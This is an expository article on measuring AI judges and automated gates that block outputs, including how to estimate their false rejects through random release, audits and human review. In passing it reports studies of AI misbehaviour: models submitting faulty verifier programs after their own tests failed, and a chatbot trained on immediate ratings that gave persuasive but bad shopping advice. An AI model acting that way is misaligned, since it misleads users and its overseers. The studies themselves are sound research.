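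A company can evaluate a judge by grouping randomly chosen answers by whether the judge prefers them. Suppose the company sends one of two answers at random for each of 10,000 prompts, and the judge prefers one of the two on 8,000 of them. About 4,000 users see the preferred answer, and 72% rate it as good. The other 4,000 see the rejected answer, and 66% rate it as good. On these prompts, following the judge raises the share of good ratings by 6 percentage points compared with sending the answer it rejected, and by 3 points compared with choosing at random. The company should leave out the 2,000 ties because the judge made no choice there.

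The same ratings can evaluate any number of other judges. The company asks each one which answer it prefers and recalculates the difference, without involving more users. If the company tests many judges, it should confirm the winner on fresh data, because the highest estimate is probably partly due to luck.

Sending a random answer half the time may be unacceptable. The company could instead send the answer the judge ranks higher 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, then weight each rating by the inverse of the probability of sending that answer. Small differences would take longer to detect.

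This design doesn't explain why users like the judge's choices. If the judge favours longer answers, the 6 points include any effect of length. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to steer its system towards a feature. The same applies to deciding whether to follow a judge.

The random draw has to determine which answer the user sees. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers logs in which users choose a model themselves, so the same personal characteristics can affect both their choice and their ratings. For example, people who pick a stronger model may ask harder questions or rate more strictly, so its average rating could be misleading even with plenty of data. Missing ratings can cause a similar bias, which is why the health-coaching study also weighted its ratings by how likely each user was to leave one.

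### Causal Judge Evaluation

So far, only the judge has changed. Evaluating a new model that writes the outputs is much harder. The weight for a logged reply is then the probability that the new model would write exactly that text, divided by the probability that the old model would. Each of these is the product of the probabilities of the reply's *tokens*, or pieces of text. If the new model gives each token in a 300-token reply a 5% higher probability than the old model does, the weight is about 2.3 million. If it gives each token a 5% lower probability, the weight is about one five-millionth.

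Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether off-policy evaluation could work under these conditions. They had five policies answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logged policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give unhelpful answers. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and GPT-5 both scored every answer, and GPT-5's scores served as the truth.

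Weighting the logged answers failed. For the three policies that differed substantially from the logged one, the effective sample was below 1% of the data. Smoothing the weights raised it to more than 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Smoothing made the weights more even, but it couldn't add answers that the logged model rarely wrote. For each new policy, the researchers defined a typical range that contained 90% of that policy's own answers. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell within it. The text probabilities were also unreliable. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample of nearly 100% before smoothing, but it had 26%. Landesberg and Narayan can't say how much each problem contributed.

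Off-policy evaluation is still reasonable for a gate despite this result, because a gate has only two possible actions and, under random release, the company knows the exact probability of each. A long reply, by contrast, has an enormous number of alternatives. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method for language models that avoids calculating text probabilities, but the method also starts from logged responses and feedback.

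Landesberg and Narayan had much better results with fresh answers. They calibrated the cheap judge on a small labelled sample by fitting a non-decreasing curve that converts its scores into expected GPT-5 scores. They then generated fresh answers from each policy, scored them with the cheap judge and converted the scores. With labels for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, this method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly. The average across all sample sizes and labelling rates was 94%. Adding the weighted logs to make a doubly robust estimate didn't help.

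Calibration improved the rankings only modestly because the raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. It mattered far more for the estimates of each policy's quality. Conventional 95% confidence intervals calculated from the raw scores contained the true value 0% of the time, because the scores were typically off by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the intervals allowed for sampling error but not for consistent bias. Intervals that also accounted for uncertainty in the calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time.

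A calibration curve learned from one model's answers may not work for another's. The researchers recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy and checking whether the converted scores are right on average. Their curve passed this check for three policies but overrated the deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 even after calibration. The patch company would therefore need to repeat the check whenever it changed its coding agent.

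These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not with users or deployment outcomes. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same developer and may share preferences that users don't. GPT-5 also scored every answer, including bad ones a gate would have blocked, so the experiment had no selective labels.

A company that calibrated its judge only on merged patches would have no labels below the threshold. Landesberg and Narayan warn that their type of calibration curve is flat outside the range of its labels. In the original patch log, patches scoring 70 or 71 worked 85% of the time, so the curve would also give a patch scoring 20 an 85% chance of working.

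Releasing some rejected outputs at random can supply the missing labels. The company fits the curve to outcomes from the whole range of scores, then corrects the curve's average prediction using the differences between real and predicted outcomes, each divided by the probability of observing that outcome. This is the same doubly robust estimator as before, but outputs at every score now have some chance of producing an outcome.

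## Testing rejected outputs outside deployment

Releasing rejected outputs at random causes some failures, so the company would benefit from a way to judge these outputs without using them. Lenders have long had such a way, because an applicant rejected by one bank often borrows from another.

### Rejected applicants who borrow elsewhere

Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so a bank can look up what happened to the people it turned away. Ditrich, in a conference paper on credit scoring, calls this approach "supplemental data" and lists insolvency registers and data swaps between companies as other sources. Gregory and Etimova (2013), in *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, describe how the credit bureau Experian looked for rejected applicants who had opened an account with another lender around the same date. Experian labelled an applicant good if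 the account stayed fewer than three payments behind over the next 12 months. About 10% to 15% of rejected applicants received that label.

In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013) evaluated this practice on a nationally representative sample of American credit records. Ignoring rejected applicants hardly affected how well the scores ranked people, but made default forecasts significantly less accurate. Like Crook and Banasik, they found that checking scores only on accepted applicants can be misleading. If AI judges behave similarly, a judge might rank rejected outputs well but poorly predict how many of them would succeed.

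The second lender's decision creates a new set of selective labels. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 people, 300 of them borrow elsewhere and 240 of those repay. The repayment rate is 80% among those 300, but it could be anywhere from 24% to 94% among all 1,000. The 300 may be safer than the rest because another lender approved them, or riskier because they were desperate enough to accept a high interest rate. The loan is also different, and *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* warns that a different lender, credit limit or set of terms can produce very different repayment.

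*How Costly is Noise?* reduces the first problem by counting defaults on the other debts that nearly all rejected applicants had, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after a mortgage application. The researchers counted only payments at least 90 days late, because counting a single late card payment would include most people who would default on a mortgage, but also many who wouldn't. They could check how well this measure tracked mortgage default only among approved applicants, because only they had mortgages.

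The closest equivalent for the patch company is a rejected patch that turns up elsewhere, perhaps because another team merged it into its own copy of the code. Such patches are probably better than the average rejected patch, since a second reviewer liked them, and the other copy of the code may differ in ways that matter.

### Prices that continue after a rejected trade

A rejected loan application produces no repayment record, but a token has a price whether or not a particular trader buys it. In *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Kamat (2026) used this fact to track tokens rejected by a program that trades newly launched tokens on the Solana blockchain. The program's filters reject most of the tokens they screen, and a separate tracker then records each rejected token's price and liquidity from the same data feed. The owner can therefore see what the market did without buying anything.

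The design calls for observations 5 minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and one day after each rejection. The data cover 2,997 rejections of 457 tokens in April 2026, and Kamat could match 1,455 of these rejections (49%) to later prices. According to a note added in October, the gaps arose because the tracker took a price every 10 minutes instead of following the planned schedule, and kept only one record per token. When the filters rejected a token again, the new record cut off the old one. The tracker also started almost a day late, after 731 of the rejections.

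The restarted records led to a false result in a companion paper, *Outcome-Classified Precision Auditing of Filter Rules in Algorithmic DEX Trading* (2026). Kamat sorted 2,402 rejections by how the token's price moved over the next 24 hours. The price at least doubled after 112 rejections, and fell by half or more without doubling after 418. Another 1,236 had only one price observation. Kamat first counted these as dead tokens, which gave the filters almost 15 good rejections for every missed gain. In all but one of these cases, the filters had rejected the same token again about ten minutes later. Kamat has withdrawn that ratio. The patch company could make a similar mistake if its coding agent resubmits rejected patches and its log keeps one record per task.

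That leaves 3.7 large falls for every doubling, but Kamat notes in a correction that this ratio alone is not evidence of skill. Suppose a token's price stays the same on average, and eventually either halves or doubles. For its average final price to equal its starting price, it must halve two times out of three (2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1). Tokens rejected at random would therefore show about two falls for every doubling, and more if new tokens usually lose value. To measure skill, Kamat would need the same counts for tokens that the filters accepted.

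Even a complete price record doesn't show what a trade would have earned because, as Kamat points out, a real order would have moved the price and might not have gone through. The price movement can be large for new tokens, whose markets hold little money. On a common type of automated exchange, a trader who puts $500 into a pool holding $5,000 pays an average of 10% more per token than the quoted price and leaves the price 21% higher.

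Follow-up therefore works only if the decision barely affects the outcome, because it records what happens after a rejection, while the company wants to know what would have happened after an acceptance. These outcomes are nearly the same for a small trade in a large market. They may also be close for sales forecasts, because next month's sales will show whether a rejected forecast was right, unless someone changes those sales by acting on a forecast. Follow-up doesn't work for patches or chatbot replies, which have no effect until someone uses them.

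### Running code and checking counterexamples

A mathematical counterexample is right or wrong whether or not anyone uses it, so a rejected one can be checked as thoroughly as an accepted one. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition from each of a set of undergraduate theorems and kept the resulting statements that were false. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval must be bounded, but on an interval without its endpoints it needn't be. A language model then proposed a *witness*, an object that meets the remaining conditions but breaks the conclusion, and a short program specific to each theorem accepted or rejected it.

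To audit these programs, one of the researchers judged 177 witnesses. Of the 101 the programs had accepted, 99 were valid. Of the 76 they had rejected, two (about 3%) were valid, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 9%. If the programs accept half of all witnesses, their recall is about 97%.

Zouak and colleagues originally planned to test the programs' code instead. They dropped this plan because judging the code was slow and subjective: the programs take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the witnesses that arise in practice. Auditing decisions on real outputs avoids that problem, and it also works for a language-model judge, which has no readable code.

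Software is harder to test because it often has to meet several requirements at once. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six validators for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. It audited 716 kernels, most of them written by AI. A kernel passed if its outputs were correct, it did the main calculation itself instead of calling a forbidden library, and its reported speed was genuine. The audit passed 172, failed 397 and left 147 undecided.

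The validators rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed, so their recall was 88% to 95%. Among the accepted kernels that the audit could decide on, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, so the validators' precision was much lower, at 33% to 48%.

Most failures involved forbidden library calls, and people can disagree about which calls a task forbids. Human reviewers checked 120 of the kernels without seeing the audit's results, under a rule that allowed openly declared library use. Of the kernels they judged clean and on which the audit reached a decision, the audit had passed only about 63%. The audit therefore probably overstates the validators' false accepts. It may also miss some false rejects, because it counts a rejection as a mistake only if the kernel passed the audit.

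The 147 undecided kernels create a second missing-outcome problem. Some would not build, and others gave results the researchers couldn't reproduce. The audit reached a verdict on every kernel in one collection but only 62% of those in another. Reviewers found defects in 8 of the 19 undecided kernels they sampled, so many of the rest may have been good. A company that leaves out whatever it can't test may again be evaluating its judge on an unrepresentative sample.

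### Verifiers that reject everything

A judge's false rejects may be concentrated in a few kinds of task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

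In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of all false rejects came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. Such programs would be hard to notice in deployment because they never make a false accept and never produce an outcome. Testing each program offline on a single solution known to be good would expose them.

The models had tested their own programs but missed these errors. In one banking task, a program allowed only a fixed list of tools that left out a harmless lookup the task permitted. It rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's test solution didn't use that lookup, so the test couldn't have revealed the mistake. The test failed for another reason, and the model submitted the program anyway. Yin and colleagues examined 16 such faulty programs in detail. For half, no valid solution had ever passed the model's tests, and for the rest, the models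 had tested only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions.

The patch company can search its log for kinds of patch that the judge never accepts. It can then give the judge fixes of each kind that engineers wrote before the judge existed and that have worked in production since. If the judge rejects those too, it is rejecting fixes that work. If it accepts them, that is weaker evidence in the judge's favor, because patches from a coding agent may look quite different. Since errors cluster by task, the company will also learn more from 100 rejected patches for 100 different tasks than from 100 for five tasks.

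### What an offline test leaves out

Suppose the company uses a copy of its system to run its test suite on all 4,000 rejected patches, and 1,800 pass. If every patch that fails the tests would also have failed in production, at most 1,800 are false rejects, and the lower bound on recall rises from 58.8% to 76%.

The 1,800 patches that passed might still have failed once merged. The copy contains the code as it was on the day of the test, so it won't show a conflict with a patch that another team merges a week later. It also has no real users, so a test can check whether a reply to a customer quotes the right price, but not whether the customer understands it. Other failures take time to appear. One kernel in the audit by Li and colleagues gave the right answer the first time it ran and wrong answers the second and third times.

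The company can measure some of this by running the same tests on merged patches, whose real outcomes it knows. Say the tests pass 98% of the merged patches that worked and 67% of those that failed. It might then try the correction used earlier for a second AI judge, but the formula gives

q = (0.45 − 0.67) / (0.98 − 0.67) = −71%,

which is impossible. The merged failures are the ones that got past the judge, so they are probably subtler than the failures among rejected patches, and the tests catch fewer of them.

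Like a second AI judge, tests can share the first judge's blind spots. If the judge and the test suite both require a bug to be fixed in one particular file, both will reject a good fix made elsewhere. The company would then count a false reject as a correct rejection, and 1,800 would no longer be an upper limit. Tests from a different source help, especially if they vary things the task leaves open, but established test suites have faults too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing checkers were faulty. For 35 of those tasks, the checker had counted skipped tests as passes.

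Offline tests are most useful when combined with random release. Suppose the company merges a random 100 of the 1,800 rejected patches that passed the tests, and 60 of them work. That implies 1,080 false rejects and a recall of 84%, with a 95% range of 82–86%. Drawing the 100 from all 4,000 rejected patches would cause about 73 failures instead of 40 and widen the range to 80–89%.

The narrower range assumes that none of the 2,200 patches that failed the tests would have worked. The company can check this by merging a small random sample of those as well. If it merges 30 and none works, up to about 10% of the 2,200 could still be good, which would put recall at about 81% instead of 84%.

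## Human review and user reports as stand-ins for outcomes

Engineers can read a rejected patch as easily as a merged one. If the patch company asks them to label a random sample of 400 of its 4,000 rejected patches, any patch the judge rejected can get a label, even though it will never produce an outcome. But these labels, like those of benchmark raters, are only opinions about whether a patch would work.

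Suppose the engineers approve 160 of the 400 sampled patches, or 40%. If every verdict is right, there are about 1,600 false rejects and recall is 78%, with a 95% range of 76% to 80%. Now suppose the engineers approve 90% of the patches that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. Then a 40% approval rate means that only 29% of the rejected patches would work, and recall is 83%. The 95% range accounts for sampling error but not for the engineers' mistakes, and labelling more patches wouldn't correct for those mistakes.

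Reviewers also have to see rejected outputs, and many teams use a judge precisely so that they don't have to. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out how much effort this saves when experts check AI-written mathematics. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of valid solutions that the AI verifier passes, and A the share of invalid ones that it passes. The average number of expert reviews per valid solution found is

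1 + (1 − p)A / (pR).

If 2% of solutions are valid and the verifier accepts 95% of those (R), experts need about 27 reviews to find each valid solution when the verifier also accepts 50% of invalid solutions (A), but only about 6 when it accepts 10%. Experts review only accepted solutions, so they can't measure R. Nie and colleagues measured it on benchmark problems with known solutions. On open research problems, the verifier might reject more valid solutions without anyone noticing.

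### A gate that ignored the judge's scores

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared human review with the automated gate on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They generated test conversations in English and Mandarin, covering situations such as dietary needs, group orders and cancellations. A language-model judge scored each conversation on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also note a suspected bug.

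In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them.

The gate missed so much partly because nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, and the gate passed all 220. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or the order confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after ordering and told the agent to confirm anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy first.

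We can therefore learn little from the gate's record about what the judge can detect. The notes aren't proof of real defects either. A gate that blocked every conversation with a note would have stopped 57% of all conversations, possibly including many good ones.

All 23 defects were false accepts, which deployment could eventually have revealed. Human review found them before a customer received the wrong order. But the count depends on one analyst, and even careful readers miss defects. When two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 flagged by both. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. The test conversations also included more difficult situations than ordinary orders would, so the results don't show how often real orders go wrong.

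### Broken builds recorded as passes

Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied an agent that turns written requests into interactive programs. An AI judge looks at each build and can trigger another attempt. Automatic checks also inspect the builds, and Xu tested whether 13 of these checks were good enough to block a release on their own.

A useful check should fire more often on broken builds than on acceptable ones. The best of the 13 checks looks for script errors. It fired on 63 of 235 broken builds (27%) and 15 of 315 acceptable ones (5%). Only one other check clearly separated the two groups after a correction for testing 13 checks. Three fired on at least 96% of builds in both groups, and three never fired. Even the script-error check would raise more false alarms than correct ones if only 10% of builds were broken.

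Some checks missed broken builds because they never ran on them. These checks have to open a build and interact with it, and the system skipped them when it classified a build as unsafe to test. Across four runs, it skipped 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones, and it recorded each skip as a pass. A check that had to interact with the build could therefore catch at most about 84% of broken builds. Xu recommends recording whether each check fired, ran without firing or didn't run. The patch company needs the same distinction for its judge. If the judge times out on large patches and the pipeline merges them anyway, the log will count the bad ones as false accepts by the judge, even though it never reviewed them.

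The judge listed no issue in 32.5% of its rejections, so a human reviewer couldn't tell why it had rejected those outputs.

### Labels that contain the judge's verdict

Xu counted a build as broken if the judge failed it or a user reported that it didn't work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaint. Xu used these labels to test the other checks and acknowledges that the labels include the judge's verdict. They can't be used to test the judge, because they make every rejection correct by definition.

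To see how misleading this can be, suppose the patch company replaces its judge with a random draw that rejects 40% of patches, and engineers report problems with 5% of the merged ones. Labels of this kind would give:

| | Labelled broken | Labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at random | 4,000 | 0 |
| Accepted at random | 300 | 5,700 |

The random draw appears to be 97% accurate and to make no false rejects because the labels treat every rejected build as bad. This is the same mistake as labelling every rejected loan applicant bad. It also distorts the results for the other checks. If the judge wrongly rejects a good build and a check correctly passes it, the labels count the pass as the check's mistake.

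A human decision to reject can be a poor label too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Only 36% showed a clear fault in the agent's work. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason for rejection. The share with a clear fault was 24% for the agent Devin and 48% for OpenAI Codex, so treating every rejection as a failure would also distort comparisons between agents.

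Acceptance is also an imperfect label. In 15% of the merged changes that Peralta and colleagues examined, a reviewer had requested revisions or edited the code, so the merged version wasn't entirely the agent's first attempt. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents, found that merging doesn't reliably indicate good code.

Seeing the judge's verdict can sway reviewers toward it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label conversation excerpts by theme. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47 when compared with labels from people who had worked unaided. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

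Expertise doesn't remove this effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a model rose from 44% to 72% once they saw its suggestions. Both experiments involved matters of interpretation, and engineers who can test a patch may be harder to sway. The company should still hide the judge's verdicts and mix merged patches with rejected ones, so that reviewers can't guess what the judge decided.

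### The Rogan–Gladen correction

People can usually label only a small sample. A company can use that sample to measure the judge's error rates, then correct the judge's verdicts on everything else. Earlier sections used this method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, for a second AI judge and for offline tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for AI judges. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, R the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and A the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

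p = Rθ + A(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − A) / (R − A).

If a judge accepts 80% of good patches, 20% of bad ones and 60% of all patches, then two thirds of the patches are good. The patch company needs labels for rejected patches as well as merged ones to make this estimate. Among merged patches alone, the acceptance rates for good and bad patches (R and A) are both 100%, so the formula would divide by zero.

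The correction works well when the judge is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two peer reviews made the same criticism. It correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones. At those rates, the correction leaves a measured share of 20% almost unchanged and lowers a share of 5% to about 2%.

The formula becomes unstable when R and A are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If a judge accepts 60% of all patches, 65% of good ones and 55% of bad ones, the formula gives θ = 50%. If the judge really accepts 57% of bad patches, θ drops to 38%. An estimate from a small sample of labels can easily be off by those two points.

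Even an accurate judge needs enough human labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the human labels included only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction fails for a gate that never rejects anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that for their batch of 100 conversations, it would put the share of defective conversations at zero or less, whatever error rates they entered. The correction works only slightly better for a gate that catches few defects. If a gate flags 10% of conversations, catches a fifth of the defective ones and raises no false alarms, then half of all conversations are defective. But that answer depends on how often the gate misses defects and how often it raises false alarms, and Zhang and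 colleagues hadn't measured their gate's false alarm rate.

The correction tolerates changes in the share of good outputs, but only while R and A stay the same. In an experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, its average error stayed below 0.007 when the labelled sample and the test data had different shares of good outputs. Their own calibration curve was off by as much as 0.14.

### Random audits

A judge's error rates can change when it starts evaluating a different agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied judges that read an agent's *trajectory*, the record of its actions, tool calls and outputs. If a judge makes more mistakes on long trajectories, its overall error rate will be higher for an agent that takes more steps.

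Suppose a team measures R and A once and reuses them for an agent whose true rates are R′ and A′. The error in that agent's corrected success rate is

[θ(R′ − R) + (1 − θ)(A′ − A)] / (R − A).

Suppose the judge's measured acceptance rates are 90% for successes and 20% for failures. A new agent succeeds 60% of the time, but its trajectories are long, and the judge accepts only 70% of its successes while still accepting 20% of its failures. The corrected success rate is then 43%, which is 17 points too low. The new agent would rank below one that succeeds 50% of the time and for which the measured rates are right.

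Differences this large may occur in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, in which three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful trajectories in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those among the longest.

The researchers then compared methods on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. The method that reused error rates misestimated an agent's success rate by up to 0.245 on average and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though the simulation supplied the exact average error rates.

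Human audits, in which experts label a random selection of each agent's trajectories, kept the bias below 0.003. The doubly robust method combines the experts' labels with predictions for the remaining trajectories. Because the selection is random, the method works regardless of what the judge's errors depend on. Directing more audits to uncertain cases hardly helped.

Measuring separate error rates for each type of trajectory was much less effective. With 48 types and 4,800 labels, the average error was still 0.077. An audit of a random 12% of trajectories had an error of about 0.02, but the comparison didn't use equal numbers of labels.

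Ameur and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real agents with live judges. They also treat the expert label as the truth, so their figure of 0.003 leaves out any gap between experts' verdicts and real outcomes. Within those limits, random audits suit an AI judge well, because the company draws the sample and can include rejected outputs. If the patch company changes its coding agent, it should audit a sample of the new patches instead of reusing the old error rates.

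### Checking results as they arrive

Teams often look at audit results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, and every extra look adds another chance of a miss. A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated after each case, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value.

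We can think of the method as a series of bets. To test a possible success rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. In a fair game, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, the method rules out that rate. The interval contains every rate the method hasn't ruled out.

Suppose engineers audit rejected patches in random order, and the company wants to test whether half of them are good. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each audit, bets a quarter of the current money at even odds that the next patch is good. Each good patch multiplies the money by 1.25, and each bad one by 0.75. If 30 of the first 40 patches are good, the $1 has grown to about $45, so the company can rule out that half of the rejected patches are good. The full method averages bets of several sizes, both for and against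 the next patch being good, and it also works when experts label only some of the cases.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, checking the results after each of up to 3,000 cases. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for confidence sequences, which were wider on average. Their guarantee also holds only if the agent doesn't change and the tasks are independent, so the company would have to start again after updating its coding agent.

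### When reviewers disagree

Audits usually treat the expert's label as correct, but experts often disagree. In *Review Arcade* (2026), human peer reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.264 with each other, and one AI model's scores correlated at 0.281 with the human scores. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a weak standard because the reviewers agreed so little.

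Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them is mistaken. A patch either fixes a bug or doesn't, for example, and further testing may settle which. Other questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, have more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) shows that forcing reviewers to pick one answer to such questions can lead a company to choose the wrong AI judge.

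Suppose ten reviewers read a reply. Four consider it harmful, three consider it harmless and three think either label is reasonable. If those last three have to choose and all pick "harmless", the majority label is "harmless" by six to four. But seven of the ten thought "harmful" was a reasonable label, which may matter more to a developer running a strict filter.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that looked best under common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected with a method that allows for several reasonable answers. A company can collect the data for this method by letting reviewers select every label they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions.

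### Ratings, complaints and real outcomes

People can also agree on a rating that turns out to be wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot to earn good ratings immediately and another to earn them after a simulated outcome. They asked 200 participants to shop for items with help from one of the two. Participants rated the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

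| Chatbot trained for | First rating (of 5) | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

First ratings made the two chatbots look equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase met the participant's needs. A judge validated against first ratings could therefore learn to approve persuasive but bad advice. The experiment used a small model and invented purchases, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

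Complaints arrive later, when users may know more, but many failures never lead to a complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to analyse 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were plainly visible. Xu's "acceptable" builds may therefore include some that failed without drawing a complaint.

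The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the requests to newer models. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. Those conversations also had only one user message, so the test doesn't show how often people complain to current models.

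The feedback users do give can be very informative. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise their answers with and without feedback from real conversations. The stronger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a separate AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. These figures are uncertain because an AI model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. In a cleaner test with planted errors, the judge preferred the right revision 55% and 81% of the time, respectively. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an AI judge to decide which complaints are valid. The company also needs to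 separate faults from personal preferences, since only 48% of the feedback applied to all users.

Users can't give feedback on outputs that the judge rejected, but human reviewers can, and releasing some of those outputs at random shows how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose engineers label 200 randomly chosen rejected patches before the company merges them. They approve 50 of the 60 that turn out to work and 28 of the 140 that fail. The engineers then label another 1,000 rejected patches. Combining all the labels and outcomes with the doubly robust method reduces the margin of error on the share of rejected patches that would work from about 6.4 to 5.3 percentage points. To get the same improvement from random release alone, the company would have to merge about 84 more rejected patches, of which about 59 would fail.

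## Retraining a judge on the outcomes it allowed

The patch company will probably want to retrain its judge as outcomes arrive, but the judge has already determined which outcomes those are. Suppose the company retrains every month:

1. The judge scores 10,000 patches, and the pipeline merges those that score 70 or more.
2. The company learns which merged patches worked.
3. It retrains the judge on those outcomes.
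4. The retrained judge decides which patches get merged next month, and so which outcomes the company can train on next.

This loop corrects overrating much better than underrating. If the judge overrates patches to configuration files, the pipeline merges them, some fail, and the next version of the judge scores them lower. Suppose instead that the judge underrates patches that fix a bug by deleting code. The coding agent writes 1,000 of these a month and 800 would work, but the judge rejects them all. The training data then contains no deletion patches, so no outcome contradicts the low scores. Precision stays at 95%, and the judge wrongly rejects another 800 patches every month.

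Retraining might still raise the scores by accident if the judge learns something from other patches that also applies to deletions, but it could just as easily lower them.

### Groups that never get accepted

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) defines a group as *censored* if a system never accepts any of its members, however often the owner retrains the system. Those rejections may or may not be mistakes. In one simulation, the first training set left out some members of a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected the whole group in every later round, and its AUROC on the collected data did not reveal the problem.

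A representative first sample doesn't rule out censoring. In another example, 70 of 100 members of a group succeed, but the records wrongly show 40% of those successes as failures. That leaves 42 recorded successes, so a model that requires at least a 50% chance of success rejects the group and collects no more data on it. Engineers could cause the same problem by mistakenly rolling back working patches. It could also arise if the company raised its threshold before a major release and retrained the judge on only the patches merged in that period. The judge might then keep rejecting some kinds of patch after the threshold came back down.

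*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) calculates how often a similar loop loses a good option. It considers an AI system that tries changes to its own software and continues with those that seem to help. The chance of permanently losing a change is

Φ((ω − Δ)/σ) × (1 − ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Δ is how much better the change really is than the current version, and σ is the noise in its first trial. The current version's recorded score overstates its quality by ω, and ρ is the chance that the system reconsiders a rejected change.

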